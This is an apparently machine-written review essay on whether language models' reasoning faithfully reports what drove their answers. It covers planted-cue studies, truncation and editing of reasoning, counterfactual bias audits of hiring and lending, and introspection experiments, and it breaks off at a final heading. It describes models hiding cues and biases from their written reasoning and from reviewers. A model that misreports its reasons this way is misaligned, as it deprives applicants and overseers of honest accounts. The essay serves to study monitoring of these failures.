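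All thirty models were also less likely to acknowledge a cue when it was correct. The median gap was about 34 percentage points, and it shrank to about 21 when the judge only had to find a mention of the cue. The gap was 19 points after dropping every question that a model could sometimes solve unaided, so the faulty chance correction explains only part of the result. There were not many correct-cue cases, with as few as 11 for some models on GPQA. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the post's human author thinks there is about an 85% chance that all its basic conclusions are accurate.

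Young cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that supports the same conclusion. On 445 logic puzzles, R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. One plausible reason is that a wrong cue conflicts with the model's own working and so needs discussing, while a correct cue agrees with it and needs no comment. If this carries over to decisions, the reasoning would be especially unlikely to mention a postcode that pushed a borderline application towards a refusal the finances could also justify.

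### What a missing mention proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A network's computation is spread over many parts that work at once, so any written account of it has to leave things out. Reasoning that omits the cue may still be accurate about what it includes.

The researchers first reproduced the usual result with three small open-weight models, none of which had special training in reasoning. For every model, dataset and type of cue, the reasoning left out the cue in at least 80% of the cases where it had switched the answer. They then ran other tests on these cases. In one, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one setting, so in those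 cases the model had been relying on text that never mentioned the cue.

Another analysis separated the part of the cue's effect that acted through the reasoning from the part that did not. Reasoning that never named the cue still carried some of its influence, much as the postcode in the loan case can affect the decision by changing how much space the model gives to a missed payment. Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that such reasoning helps produce the answer. But a reader trying to find out what drove the answer would miss the cue whether the account was incomplete or unfaithful.

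Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They ran each question with its cue 128 times and estimated the chance that at least one of k runs that followed the cue would mention it. For the professor cue, the small Gemma model reached nearly 90% with 16 runs, which they take as a sign that the mention was missing for lack of space. But any model that occasionally mentions the cue will do so at least once if it is run enough times. If each run had an independent 13% chance of a mention, the chance of at least one in 16 runs would be 89%. The results for the metadata and black-square cues are more informative. Extra runs hardly helped there, so those models apparently almost never mention such cues.

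Meek and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, also look for unfaithfulness in cases that the standard test drops, where the model kept its correct answer despite a misleading cue. These made up 67–76% of their cases, and many models failed to mention the cue there too. They call this hidden unfaithfulness. That seems too strict a standard for judging whether a model reports what drove its answer. The cue may have made the wrong answer somewhat more likely, but a single run with an unchanged answer doesn't show that, and a model has no obvious reason to report a cue that it read and ignored.

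### Cutting and editing the reasoning

Besides planting cues to see whether the reasoning mentions them, researchers can change the reasoning itself and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the main versions of this experiment, using a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's reasoning averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

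One of their examples concerns an invented people, the Huhulians, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The model multiplies the two numbers and chooses 7.2%. The experimenters then change 24% to 20% in one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue. It now calculates 6%, which isn't among the options, and chooses 4.67%. The question still said 24%, so the model was following its written reasoning rather than the question.

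The researchers also cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer straight away. The effect depended heavily on the task. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. It did so less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one on elementary science facts. The model could already answer 96% of the easiest science questions without any reasoning, so reasoning could correct few of its answers there.

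However, answers didn't always depend most on the reasoning in tasks where it helped most. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models' answers depended less on their reasoning on most tasks, presumably because those models needed it less.

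In a further test, replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't simply benefiting from extra computing time. In another, paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original, so the useful information didn't depend on the exact wording. This is mildly encouraging for summaries, since rewording alone shouldn't lose anything that mattered to the answer. But the result comes from a 2023 model, and reinforcement learning has since changed how models reason.

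In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and Kotadia (2026) tested how a reasoning step's influence on the answer varies with its position. They took correctly answered problems in syntax, logic and arithmetic, corrupted a step at different positions and cut off everything after it. A step's influence peaked at what they call the reasoning horizon. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, summarize the finding as a horizon 70–85% of the way through the text, beyond which steps have almost no influence. If closed models behave similarly, a summary that covers only the closing notes, like GPT-5.6 Sol's in the letter problem, covers the part that influenced the answer least.

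### Step removal in closed models

Basu and Chakraborty's own study appears to give customers of closed models a test they need, one that examines reasoning without access to the model's internals. They asked 16 models to think step by step, split each response into sentences, and removed one sentence at a time. Each time, they gave the model the question and the remaining sentences and asked for the answer again. Their necessity score is the share of sentences whose removal changed the answer. Their sufficiency score is how often the model reached the original answer from the question and a single sentence.

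Basu and Chakraborty describe no way of obtaining raw reasoning from closed models, so the sentences they tested from those models can only have come from the visible response. A closed reasoning model has usually worked out its answer before that response begins, so the steps in it are closer to an explanation of the answer than to the reasoning that produced it. On 486 medical questions, removing a step changed Claude Opus 4.6's answer less than 2% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty regard such reasoning as decorative. That may be true of the explanation a customer reads, but the result doesn't show whether Claude depended on its hidden reasoning.

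Even for the visible text, a model that uses its reasoning can get a low score, because the question stays in the prompt and the model can solve it again, or because two sentences may make the same point. Basu and Chakraborty reply that explaining GPT-5.4's score of 0.1% on judging whether film reviews are positive this way would require at least 1,000 independent lines of reasoning. This calculation is wrong, because if two sentences are each enough to support the answer, removing either one leaves the other, and both score zero.

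The high scores are even more doubtful. The study's most striking claim is that OpenAI's o4-mini reasons genuinely, based on a necessity score of 88.3% and a sufficiency score of 1.6% on the film reviews. A review can only be judged positive or negative, so random guessing would recover the earlier verdict about half the time. Yet o4-mini recovered it only 1.6% of the time, even though it was still given the full review. More likely, it often returned no readable verdict and the scoring counted that as a changed answer.

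A similar problem had already occurred in the same study. On a news-classification task, the scoring program at first misread Claude's long responses and gave a necessity score of 73%. After the program was fixed, the score was 3.5%. Kimi-K2.5's results are odd in the same way as o4-mini's. Without written steps, it scored 0% on the same two-way choice in follow-up tests, far below guessing. Until someone checks the raw responses, the claim that reinforcement learning determines whether reasoning is genuine or decorative rests mainly on results from DeepSeek's open-weight models. These scored about 91–93% on school mathematics, where there are many possible answers and a sufficiency score of 6% is unremarkable.

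### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Opus's tendency to state an AIME answer and then verify it suggests that a model can settle on an answer well before its reasoning reaches one. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine open-weight models. At the end of each reasoning step, they used the model's internal values to estimate its probability of giving the correct answer at that point. They counted the model as committed if the probability was above 30%, then checked whether the text so far had stated the answer.

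The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. In the largest group of mismatches (58.0% of about 168,000), the internal estimate had already stabilized, but the text still read as if the question were open. In one check, the researchers replaced the text of such steps with other text, and the accuracy of the final answers hardly changed, so those steps were evidently unnecessary.

The 61.9% figure is not a rate of honest reasoning. People who write out a proof often know the conclusion from the start and state it last, and this measure would count most of their proof as a mismatch even if every line were true. Agreement ranged from about 4% for one model on a planning task to about 92% for another on a set of knowledge questions. The study does show that the order of the text is poor evidence of when the model reached its view. A model may write a paragraph weighing refusal against approval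 after it has effectively settled on refusal. Checking this requires access to the network's internal values, so outsiders can't do it for a closed model.

No editing experiment can show why the model wrote a particular sentence in its reasoning, which is the question planted cues address. If removing the sentence about the missed payment turns the bank's refusal into an approval, that sentence influenced the decision, but removing it can't show whether the model wrote it because of the postcode. Lanham and colleagues similarly note that reasoning can influence an answer and still not be faithful.

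### When the model can't do without its reasoning

Most planted cues give the model the letter of an answer. Using one requires no reasoning, so the model can act on it without writing anything down. Anthropic acknowledges that its questions weren't difficult enough to require reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid revealing what it was doing.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, tested the idea in August 2025. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and studied whether an automated monitor could detect when they used it. According to METR's *june august 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed to reason to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to tell. This is a lower standard than open acknowledgment, because a model could meet it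 by working through the clue without describing it as one, but it would usually be enough for someone investigating what drove an answer.

METR's result and Chen and colleagues' finding that mentions become rarer on harder questions can both hold if mentions depend on how much working the cue requires, rather than on how difficult the question is. METR made the cue itself hard to use. A harder question doesn't do that, because a model that can't solve a graduate chemistry problem can copy the letter from the metadata as easily as it could on a school question, and it has more need to.

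Li and colleagues' results complicate this a little. In their tests, the tasks on which reasoning helped most were often those where the text was the least reliable guide to when the model had reached its answer. But their measure concerns timing, and a text can misrepresent when the model settled on an answer while still containing the calculation behind it. METR's reply seems largely right for influences that take several steps to work through.

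Neither body of evidence covers decisions like the bank's. The low mention rates come from exam questions with one correct option and a cue that gives the answer away. The studies that cut or edit reasoning used exam questions, mathematics, logic puzzles and short classification tasks, and METR's result applies to questions that the models couldn't otherwise answer. In a loan application, some influences require written working and others don't. If the model has to combine twelve months of bank statements to check whether the applicant can afford the repayments, it will probably need to write the figures down, and an error in them should be visible in the raw reasoning. A postcode can make a refusal more likely without any such working, as a professor's opinion can influence an exam answer, and mention rates have been lowest and most erratic for influences of this kind.

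## Audits that find bias by changing the input

In an input-change test, the auditor changes one attribute of a request, such as the postcode on a loan application, and keeps the rest the same. The auditor then sends each version many times and compares the decisions. Because the test uses only the answers, it can detect an influence that appears in neither the raw reasoning nor the summary.

Economists developed the method to study employers. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) describes the traditional version, the correspondence audit, in which researchers send employers CVs that match in every job-relevant respect and differ only in a signal of a trait such as race or sex. In the classic 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. According to Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in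 *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, CVs with distinctively White names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Models are easier to test than employers because researchers can give a model the same CV hundreds of times, which an employer would notice.

### Reading a gap between two versions

Suppose an auditor sends a model the same CV under two names, with 400 runs for each. The model recommends an interview in 208 runs (52%) under name A and 184 (46%) under name B. The gap is 6 points, but it would come out differently if the auditor repeated the test. With rates p_A and p_B and n runs per version, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it varies by chance, is:

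√[p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n]

The standard error here is about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 13 points, so the name may have had no effect or an effect twice as large as the one observed.

To plan a better test, the auditor can work backwards. Suppose the true rates are 52% and 46%, and the auditor wants 80% power, meaning that four out of five such tests would detect the gap. The number of runs needed per version is:

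n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

That gives roughly 1,085, and a gap half as large would need about four times as many. Better sampling can reduce the number needed. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites work by Hartmann and colleagues that reached a target level of error with up to 40 times fewer queries than a standard sampling scheme.

Even a precise answer for one CV may not hold for others, so auditors usually send many different CVs, each under both names. If b pairs get an interview only under name A and c pairs only under name B, the gap in interview rates across N pairs is (b − c)/N. McNemar's test checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would produce. Pairing removes the variation between strong and weak CVs, so the same number of runs can detect a smaller gap. Gao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, on 24,024 pairs. The White-coded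 name alone got a callback in 953 pairs, and the Black-coded name alone in 443. The gap was 2.12 percentage points, with an interval of 1.82 to 2.43.

A result like this shows that changing the name changed decisions on average, for those CVs and that prompt. It doesn't show how the name affected decisions, whether it decided any particular application, or whether attributes the auditor didn't change also have an effect.

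The auditor also can't be sure what the name conveyed, since a name can suggest class or nationality as well as race. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), another hiring audit, cautions that name lists from US sources may not carry the same associations elsewhere. Using many names for each group reduces the influence of any single name's quirks, but it doesn't remove associations that most of the group's names share. This is a problem for anyone claiming that a model discriminates by race, but it matters less to an applicant who wants to know whether the name affected the result at all.

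### Hiring decisions and what the reasoning said

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, combined this test with a check of the models' reasoning. They took 111 CVs from people in information technology, varied the names and pronouns to signal the candidate's race (Black or White) and gender (male or female), and asked models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias.

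With a bare prompt, the gaps by race and gender were close to zero. The researchers then added realistic details about the employer, such as the location and the culture statement from Meta's careers page. With these details, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when answering only yes or no. Asking for written reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it came back when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points, and where they appeared they favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the diversity language from Meta's statement made little difference.

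Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote in their answers, which the prompt limited to one or two sentences. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any mention of race or gender. Answers this short leave out a lot, so this is weak evidence about what longer hidden reasoning would contain.

The test of Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning mode is more informative. Claude's interview rate was 10 to 11 points higher for Black and for female candidates, and its decision flipped on 63 CVs. None of its reasoning for those CVs acknowledged race or gender. Karvonen and Marks call the example they print an "exact, unedited output trace" but don't say whether it is Claude's raw reasoning or Anthropic's summary. It was probably raw, since Anthropic summarized only the longest of Claude 4's thought processes.

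In that example, the model receives the same CV under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both texts list about 20 years of experience, an engineering degree and leadership as strengths, and the CV's format and lack of private-sector technology as weaknesses. The weaknesses are minor concerns about a candidate worth interviewing in Williams's text, but the reasons for rejection in Baker's. Either text would look reasonable to someone who saw only that one.

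A network can respond to a name without producing any text about it, so Claude's omission may not have been concealment, even though the prompt had told it not to let race or gender count. Karvonen and Marks found hints in the models' internal values that demographic information was active while the written reasoning left it out, but they drew no strong conclusion because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis. Separate experiments test whether models can report such influences at all.

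Karvonen and Marks also tested what a college affiliation conveyed to models. They removed the candidates' names and added membership of an alumni network from one of two historically Black institutions (Howard and Morehouse) or two mainly White ones (Georgetown and Emory). Open-weight models favoured the candidates from the Black institutions. A college can signal prestige or region as well as race, so the researchers used separate data to identify the patterns associated with race and gender in the models' internal values, then edited those values to neutralize them. The gap shrank to a low level, which suggests that perceived race caused much of it. Outsiders can't run this test on a closed model because they can't edit its internal values.

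### Searching for factors nobody listed

An auditor who tests only names will not discover an effect of informal writing. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for factors to test. A language model reads 30 sample applications and proposes factors that might sway a decision, without seeing any of the tested model's responses. A second model edits each application to strengthen or weaken one factor. A third discards factors whose edits also change something else relevant, which removed 42% of the candidates. For example, lengthening a CV almost always added achievements to it.

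The system then tests the remaining factors on growing batches of applications, starting with 200. It uses McNemar's test and tightens the significance threshold to allow for the number of factors, because testing 100 factors at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms. It stops early when a result is already clear or is unlikely to become clear. It also drops any factor that appears as a reason in more than 30% of the tested model's relevant responses. The final list contains factors that shift decisions and mostly go unmentioned.

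The researchers applied this to hiring, loan approval and university admissions. They tested three open-weight models (Gemma 3 in two sizes and QwQ-32B) and four closed ones (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Sonnet 4). For admissions, they prompted the models to reason step by step and end the response with a decision, so they checked reasoning written into the answer. The same is very probably true of the other two tasks. The results therefore don't show what any of the closed models wrote in hidden reasoning.

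The system flagged 52 biases, with an average gap of 3.4 points. Five of the seven models favoured women in hiring, and five did in lending. All the flagged gaps on race or ethnicity favoured applicants from minorities. Some biases were not directly about identity. Both Gemma models approved more loans when the application used formal language, and QwQ preferred Spanish speakers for an IT job that didn't require Spanish. The preference for Spanish speakers may be partly ethnic, since in a small follow-up on other models, Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German had almost no effect.

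In a loan case similar to the postcode example, a 55-year-old janitor in Dayton, Ohio, reports an annual income of $156,564 and applies for a motorcycle loan. When the application lists him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 calls the income implausible for a janitor, raises possible fraud and rejects him. When it lists him as African American, Claude calls the same income strong and approves the loan. Across 1,490 pairs of applications, those that stated a minority ethnicity had an approval rate 6 percentage points higher. Claude cited ethnicity in only 1.7% of the responses where its decision flipped.

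The janitor's case alone proves very little. The reported gap and p-value imply about 150 flipped pairs, roughly 120 favouring the minority version and 30 favouring the other. If chance flips are equally common in both directions, about 30 of the 120 also happened by chance, and the janitor could be one of them. The 6-point average is solid evidence about Claude's loan decisions under this prompt, but these data don't show which rejected applicants would otherwise have got a loan.

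Models did mention many of the largest influences. Moving a candidate's address to the employer's city raised interview rates by 20 points in one test, and the model cited location every time. Good English had an effect of 21.5 points in hiring, and the reasoning mentioned it in 79% of cases. In loan decisions, its effect was much smaller and the reasoning usually didn't mention it. A model can easily cite a factor that people consider relevant to the job. Most of the unmentioned factors would look odd as reasons, though some may be legitimate considerations that the model left out.

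Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics far more than the other models. In one test, it mentioned race in 67.5% of its ordinary admissions responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, and sometimes counted it in the applicant's favour. In loan decisions, it might note an applicant's background and dismiss it as irrelevant to the finances. The system's rules count a dismissal as a mention, so Grok looks more open. But if the background did affect the decision, calling it irrelevant would mislead a reader more than not mentioning it.

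Small effects evidently make the list of 52 partly by luck. When the researchers regenerated the edits for nine hiring factors and retested Gemma 3 12B, the four factors flagged in earlier runs produced an average gap of about 1.6 points, while the five unflagged factors, such as willingness to relocate, averaged about 2.0. A factor's absence from the list is therefore poor evidence that it had no effect.

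Arcuschin and colleagues also compared QwQ, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each had three unmentioned biases on the loan task. The paper reports that both models openly cited about 97% of the factors that significantly affected their decisions, but this figure looks like a counting error. For QwQ, it represents 96 of 99 factors, and the paper's own breakdown shows that 25 of those 96 had no significant effect. The comparison therefore gives little support to the suggestion that reasoning training doesn't make models more open about natural biases. Chua and Evans had found a large benefit with planted cues, but whether reasoning training helps with natural biases remains an open question.

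### Audits of newer models

Gao and colleagues ran their name test on 14 models, including four released in 2026. Of those four, GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender, while Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GLM-5.1 favoured Black-coded names by 0.7 to 1.6 points. Of all 14, only the 2023 model favoured White-coded names. The models answered with one word, and the researchers switched off GPT-5.4-mini's hidden reasoning, so there was no reasoning text to compare with the decisions.

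A name can affect individual decisions even when the average gap is zero. GPT-5.4-mini changed its decision in 1,775 of the 24,024 pairs (about 7%), favoring the White-coded name in 871 and the Black-coded name in 904. Gao and colleagues used settings that should make each decision repeatable. If the decisions were repeatable, the name swap caused all of these changes, in no consistent racial direction. But hosted models can vary slightly even with these settings, and sending each CV twice with the same name would have shown how many changes were due to chance.

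The prompt was also sparse, with only a few facts about the job and a short candidate profile. Karvonen and Marks had found that bare prompts can make a biased model look fair, so this null result doesn't show that GPT-5.4-mini would be fair in a real hiring system. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) similarly found that models' decisions shifted when the models had to work out a person's gender and race from a puzzle instead of being told, even when they solved the puzzle correctly.

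The direction of bias also depends on the setting. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised CVs in a Singaporean context, where languages spoken and hobbies still signalled ethnicity and gender, respectively. CVs associated with Chinese and Caucasian men did systematically better than those associated with Malay and Indian women, nearly the opposite of the American results. Asking for a rationale didn't reliably reduce the bias and may have increased it in some models.

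*A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) collected 506 cases in which GPT-5.4 agents made different everyday choices depending on the background of the person they were acting for. Agents acting for non-binary people tended to choose privacy. All of them made their own name tag instead of taking a printed one, and 90% waited for an enclosed service window instead of using an open desk. Two other models showed broadly the same biases. Audits don't usually test choices like these, but the 506 cases come from a search for bias, so they don't show how common it is.

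Tests with reasoning switched off may not predict how a model behaves with it on. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) looked at matched pairs and found that thinking created roughly five times as many disagreements within pairs as it resolved. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared five frontier models with and without thinking and found that thinking made judgments considerably more consistent across demographic versions. The tasks and models differed, so both results may hold. An auditor should use the same mode as the customer.

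The second study collected full reasoning where the provider exposed it and summaries otherwise, then searched these texts for words associated with particular moral theories. Only 25 of Claude's 286 texts contained any, because Claude tended to paraphrase the ideas. A search of summaries for words like "race" could miss indirect references in the same way.

### What repeated runs add

A summary describes a single run. If the bank's customer reads that the model refused a loan because the income looked implausible, that may accurately describe the raw reasoning. To find out whether the model accepts the same income from someone else, an auditor has to run the other version of the application, and has to repeat the comparison many times to show that the difference occurs more often than chance.

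Repeated runs can also suggest how an influence works. In *Thought Branches* (2025), researchers asked the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to evaluate CVs for an IT job and sampled its reasoning 500 times for each demographic version of each CV. They grouped similar sentences and measured how much the chance of an interview changed after each kind of sentence appeared. If one kind lowers that chance and appears more often under one name, the name probably affects the decision partly through that kind of sentence, even though the reasoning never mentions race or gender.

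An outsider can do only a rough version of this with a closed model. The bank could collect 1,000 summaries for each postcode and count how many discuss the missed payment. If 60% did for one postcode and 35% for the other, the postcode would be changing what the summaries discuss, and probably what the model thinks about. The bank couldn't tell how much of the difference came from the raw reasoning and how much from the summarizer, which may treat the two postcodes differently.

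## Experiments on whether models can report the causes of their answers

Instead of comparing thousands of decisions, the bank could ask the model why it refused an application. This after-the-fact explanation would be good evidence only if the model can detect what drove its answer. Psychologists faced the same problem with people in the 1970s.

### What people say about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people think of a plausible cause and report it as their reason. They are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

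In one experiment, 81 male psychology students memorized a list of word pairs, some of which were meant to influence a later task. For example, the researchers expected students who had learned "ocean–moon" to answer "Tide" more often when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students giving the expected word rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

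Some of these reasons may have been true, because 10% of students gave the expected word without memorizing the pairs. The pairs therefore changed the answers of only about half the students who gave that word after memorizing them, and nobody can tell which half. When the researchers asked directly whether the pairs had affected them, about a third of the students said they probably had. That isn't good evidence of awareness, because for some words no student reported an effect, and for at least one word more than twice as many students reported an effect as the pair had probably influenced.

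In another experiment, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from a John Updike novel and removed a description of a baby's messy crib from some copies. The description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract, yet 86% of those whose copies included it said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect, so both groups were probably relying on general ideas about what moves readers.

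Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the studies behind the argument used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that its subjects had access to their mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson also acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their experiments therefore show that a sincere, fluent explanation can miss the real cause, but not how often this happens in ordinary life.

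### What would count as introspection in a model

A language model can also explain itself wrongly by imitating the many self-explanations people wrote in its training text. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and claimed to have "read the poem aloud several times", which it had no means of doing. They think the account was most likely a complete fabrication that mimicked human writers.

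They propose a lightweight definition of introspection, under which a self-report counts if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism of the model and a causal process links that state to the report. The account of the poem fails this test. Their example of a report that passes concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks tokens. At a low temperature, an older Gemini model described its recent responses as consistent and focused, and correctly estimated that its temperature was low. The causal link was that the temperature had shaped the responses on which the model based its estimate. At a high temperature, the same question didn't produce an accurate report.

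Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that this definition is too generous. They compare it to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so could anyone else in the room. They instead require privileged access, meaning that the model must learn about its internal state more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. This is the right standard for the bank, which gains nothing from a self-report that any outsider could match.

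Song and colleagues then had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two Gemini models write a sentence and judge their own temperature from it. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, even when this was wrong. They also judged their own temperature no better than other models did. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) says this result shows that an outside model can infer the temperature, but neither kind of judgment was more accurate than chance. Temperature is also an unfair test of introspection in general, because the sampling software applies it to the network's final scores and never feeds it to the network, so the models had no internal record of it to draw on.

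*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a model's report of its internal state to count as introspection. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The link between state and report must lie inside the network, which rules out a model that works out its state by rereading its own output. The model must also register the state before reporting it, rather than just producing a word that the state made likely. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence for this last condition.

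Suppose the bank's model reports that the postcode counted against an applicant. It might be right only because it has learned that lenders often treat postcodes this way. To meet Lindsey's conditions, it would have to report something different for applications where the postcode had no effect, without inferring the difference from its own written reasoning.

### Predicting behaviour and reporting weights

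In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For example, they asked a model what the second character of its response would be if it were asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". Asking about a feature of the response prevents the model from just completing the phrase. The models had to predict without writing any reasoning.

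Models predicted their own behaviour badly without training, so the researchers trained each one on examples of its own behaviour and trained other models on the same examples. On new tasks, the open-weight model Llama 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. In the reverse test, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. More training examples didn't close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude's responses. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour (35.4%) better than its old behaviour (21.7%), although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

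Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts features of its own answers by self-simulation, in which it internally computes the answer it would give and then extracts the feature in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of longer responses, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. But simulating an answer doesn't reveal what caused it. To determine whether a postcode drives a refusal, the model would have to simulate its answers to two versions of the application that differ only in the postcode and compare them.

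In the paper's experiment closest to the bank's problem, models had to predict whether a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would make them change an answer. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the more common outcome. Both models had learned when Llama tends to change its answer, but Llama showed no privileged access, since it predicted itself no better than GPT-4o did.

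Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models about causes more directly. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary customers, each shopping for something different. "Macbeth", for instance, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight w between −100 and +100, and Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher score:

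score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the flat's values on the five attributes, adjusted to a common scale. The researchers showed the models 50 choices per customer but never the weights. They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model was applying. In separate conversations, where the model could not look back at its choices, they asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute.

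The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Before training, the same models gave reports almost unrelated to these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half, and the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found in people is about 0.80, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of Nisbett and Wilson.

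Even so, reports at this level contain many errors. If both sets of weights followed bell-shaped distributions centred on zero, a correlation of 0.54 would mean that about a third of the reported weights had the wrong sign, so the model would report favouring something that counted against an option. With a correlation of 0.74, the share would be just under a quarter. An auditor interested in one attribute can't tell whether the report on it is wrong.

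Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Training a model to act on certain preferences may also train it to describe them, without any inspection of its internal states. Training the models to report their preferences also improved their reports on preferences that the researchers had not instilled, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But these preferences concerned choices such as which cereal Jean Valjean would buy, and another model with similar common sense might guess the weights behind them equally well. The condo and cereal choices also involved nothing that a company would want its model to deny, so they are a poor guide to how a model would report giving weight to ethnicity.

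### Detecting inserted concepts

Lindsey instead changed the model's internal state himself. In one example, he recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations (the internal values of the network) while it read text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for a comparison text. He then added the difference to its activations during another conversation, in which he had told Claude that researchers might inject "thoughts" this way. Claude reported that it noticed an injected thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before writing anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

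Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did this about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected the concept at the best layer and strength, and other models did it less often. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms in a similar set-up. If there are no false alarms, a model that reports an injection is very probably right, but a denial is much weaker evidence. For example, if a researcher injects a concept in half of all trials and the model detects 20% of the injections with no false alarms, a denial lowers the chance that there was an injection only from 50% to 44%.

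Detecting something unusual is also easier than identifying it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with large open models, which could detect an injection even when they couldn't reliably name the concept. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". A loan model with this ability might detect that something odd had affected its decision but misidentify it.

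A model may not detect a learned bias as odd, since the bias is part of how the model normally works. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) partly addresses this worry. In models trained to report simple internal signals, the parts of the network that detected outside interference also helped report signals from the model's own processing. But the overlap was only moderate, and the paper leaves open whether models without such training have privileged access.

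### Where self-reports fail

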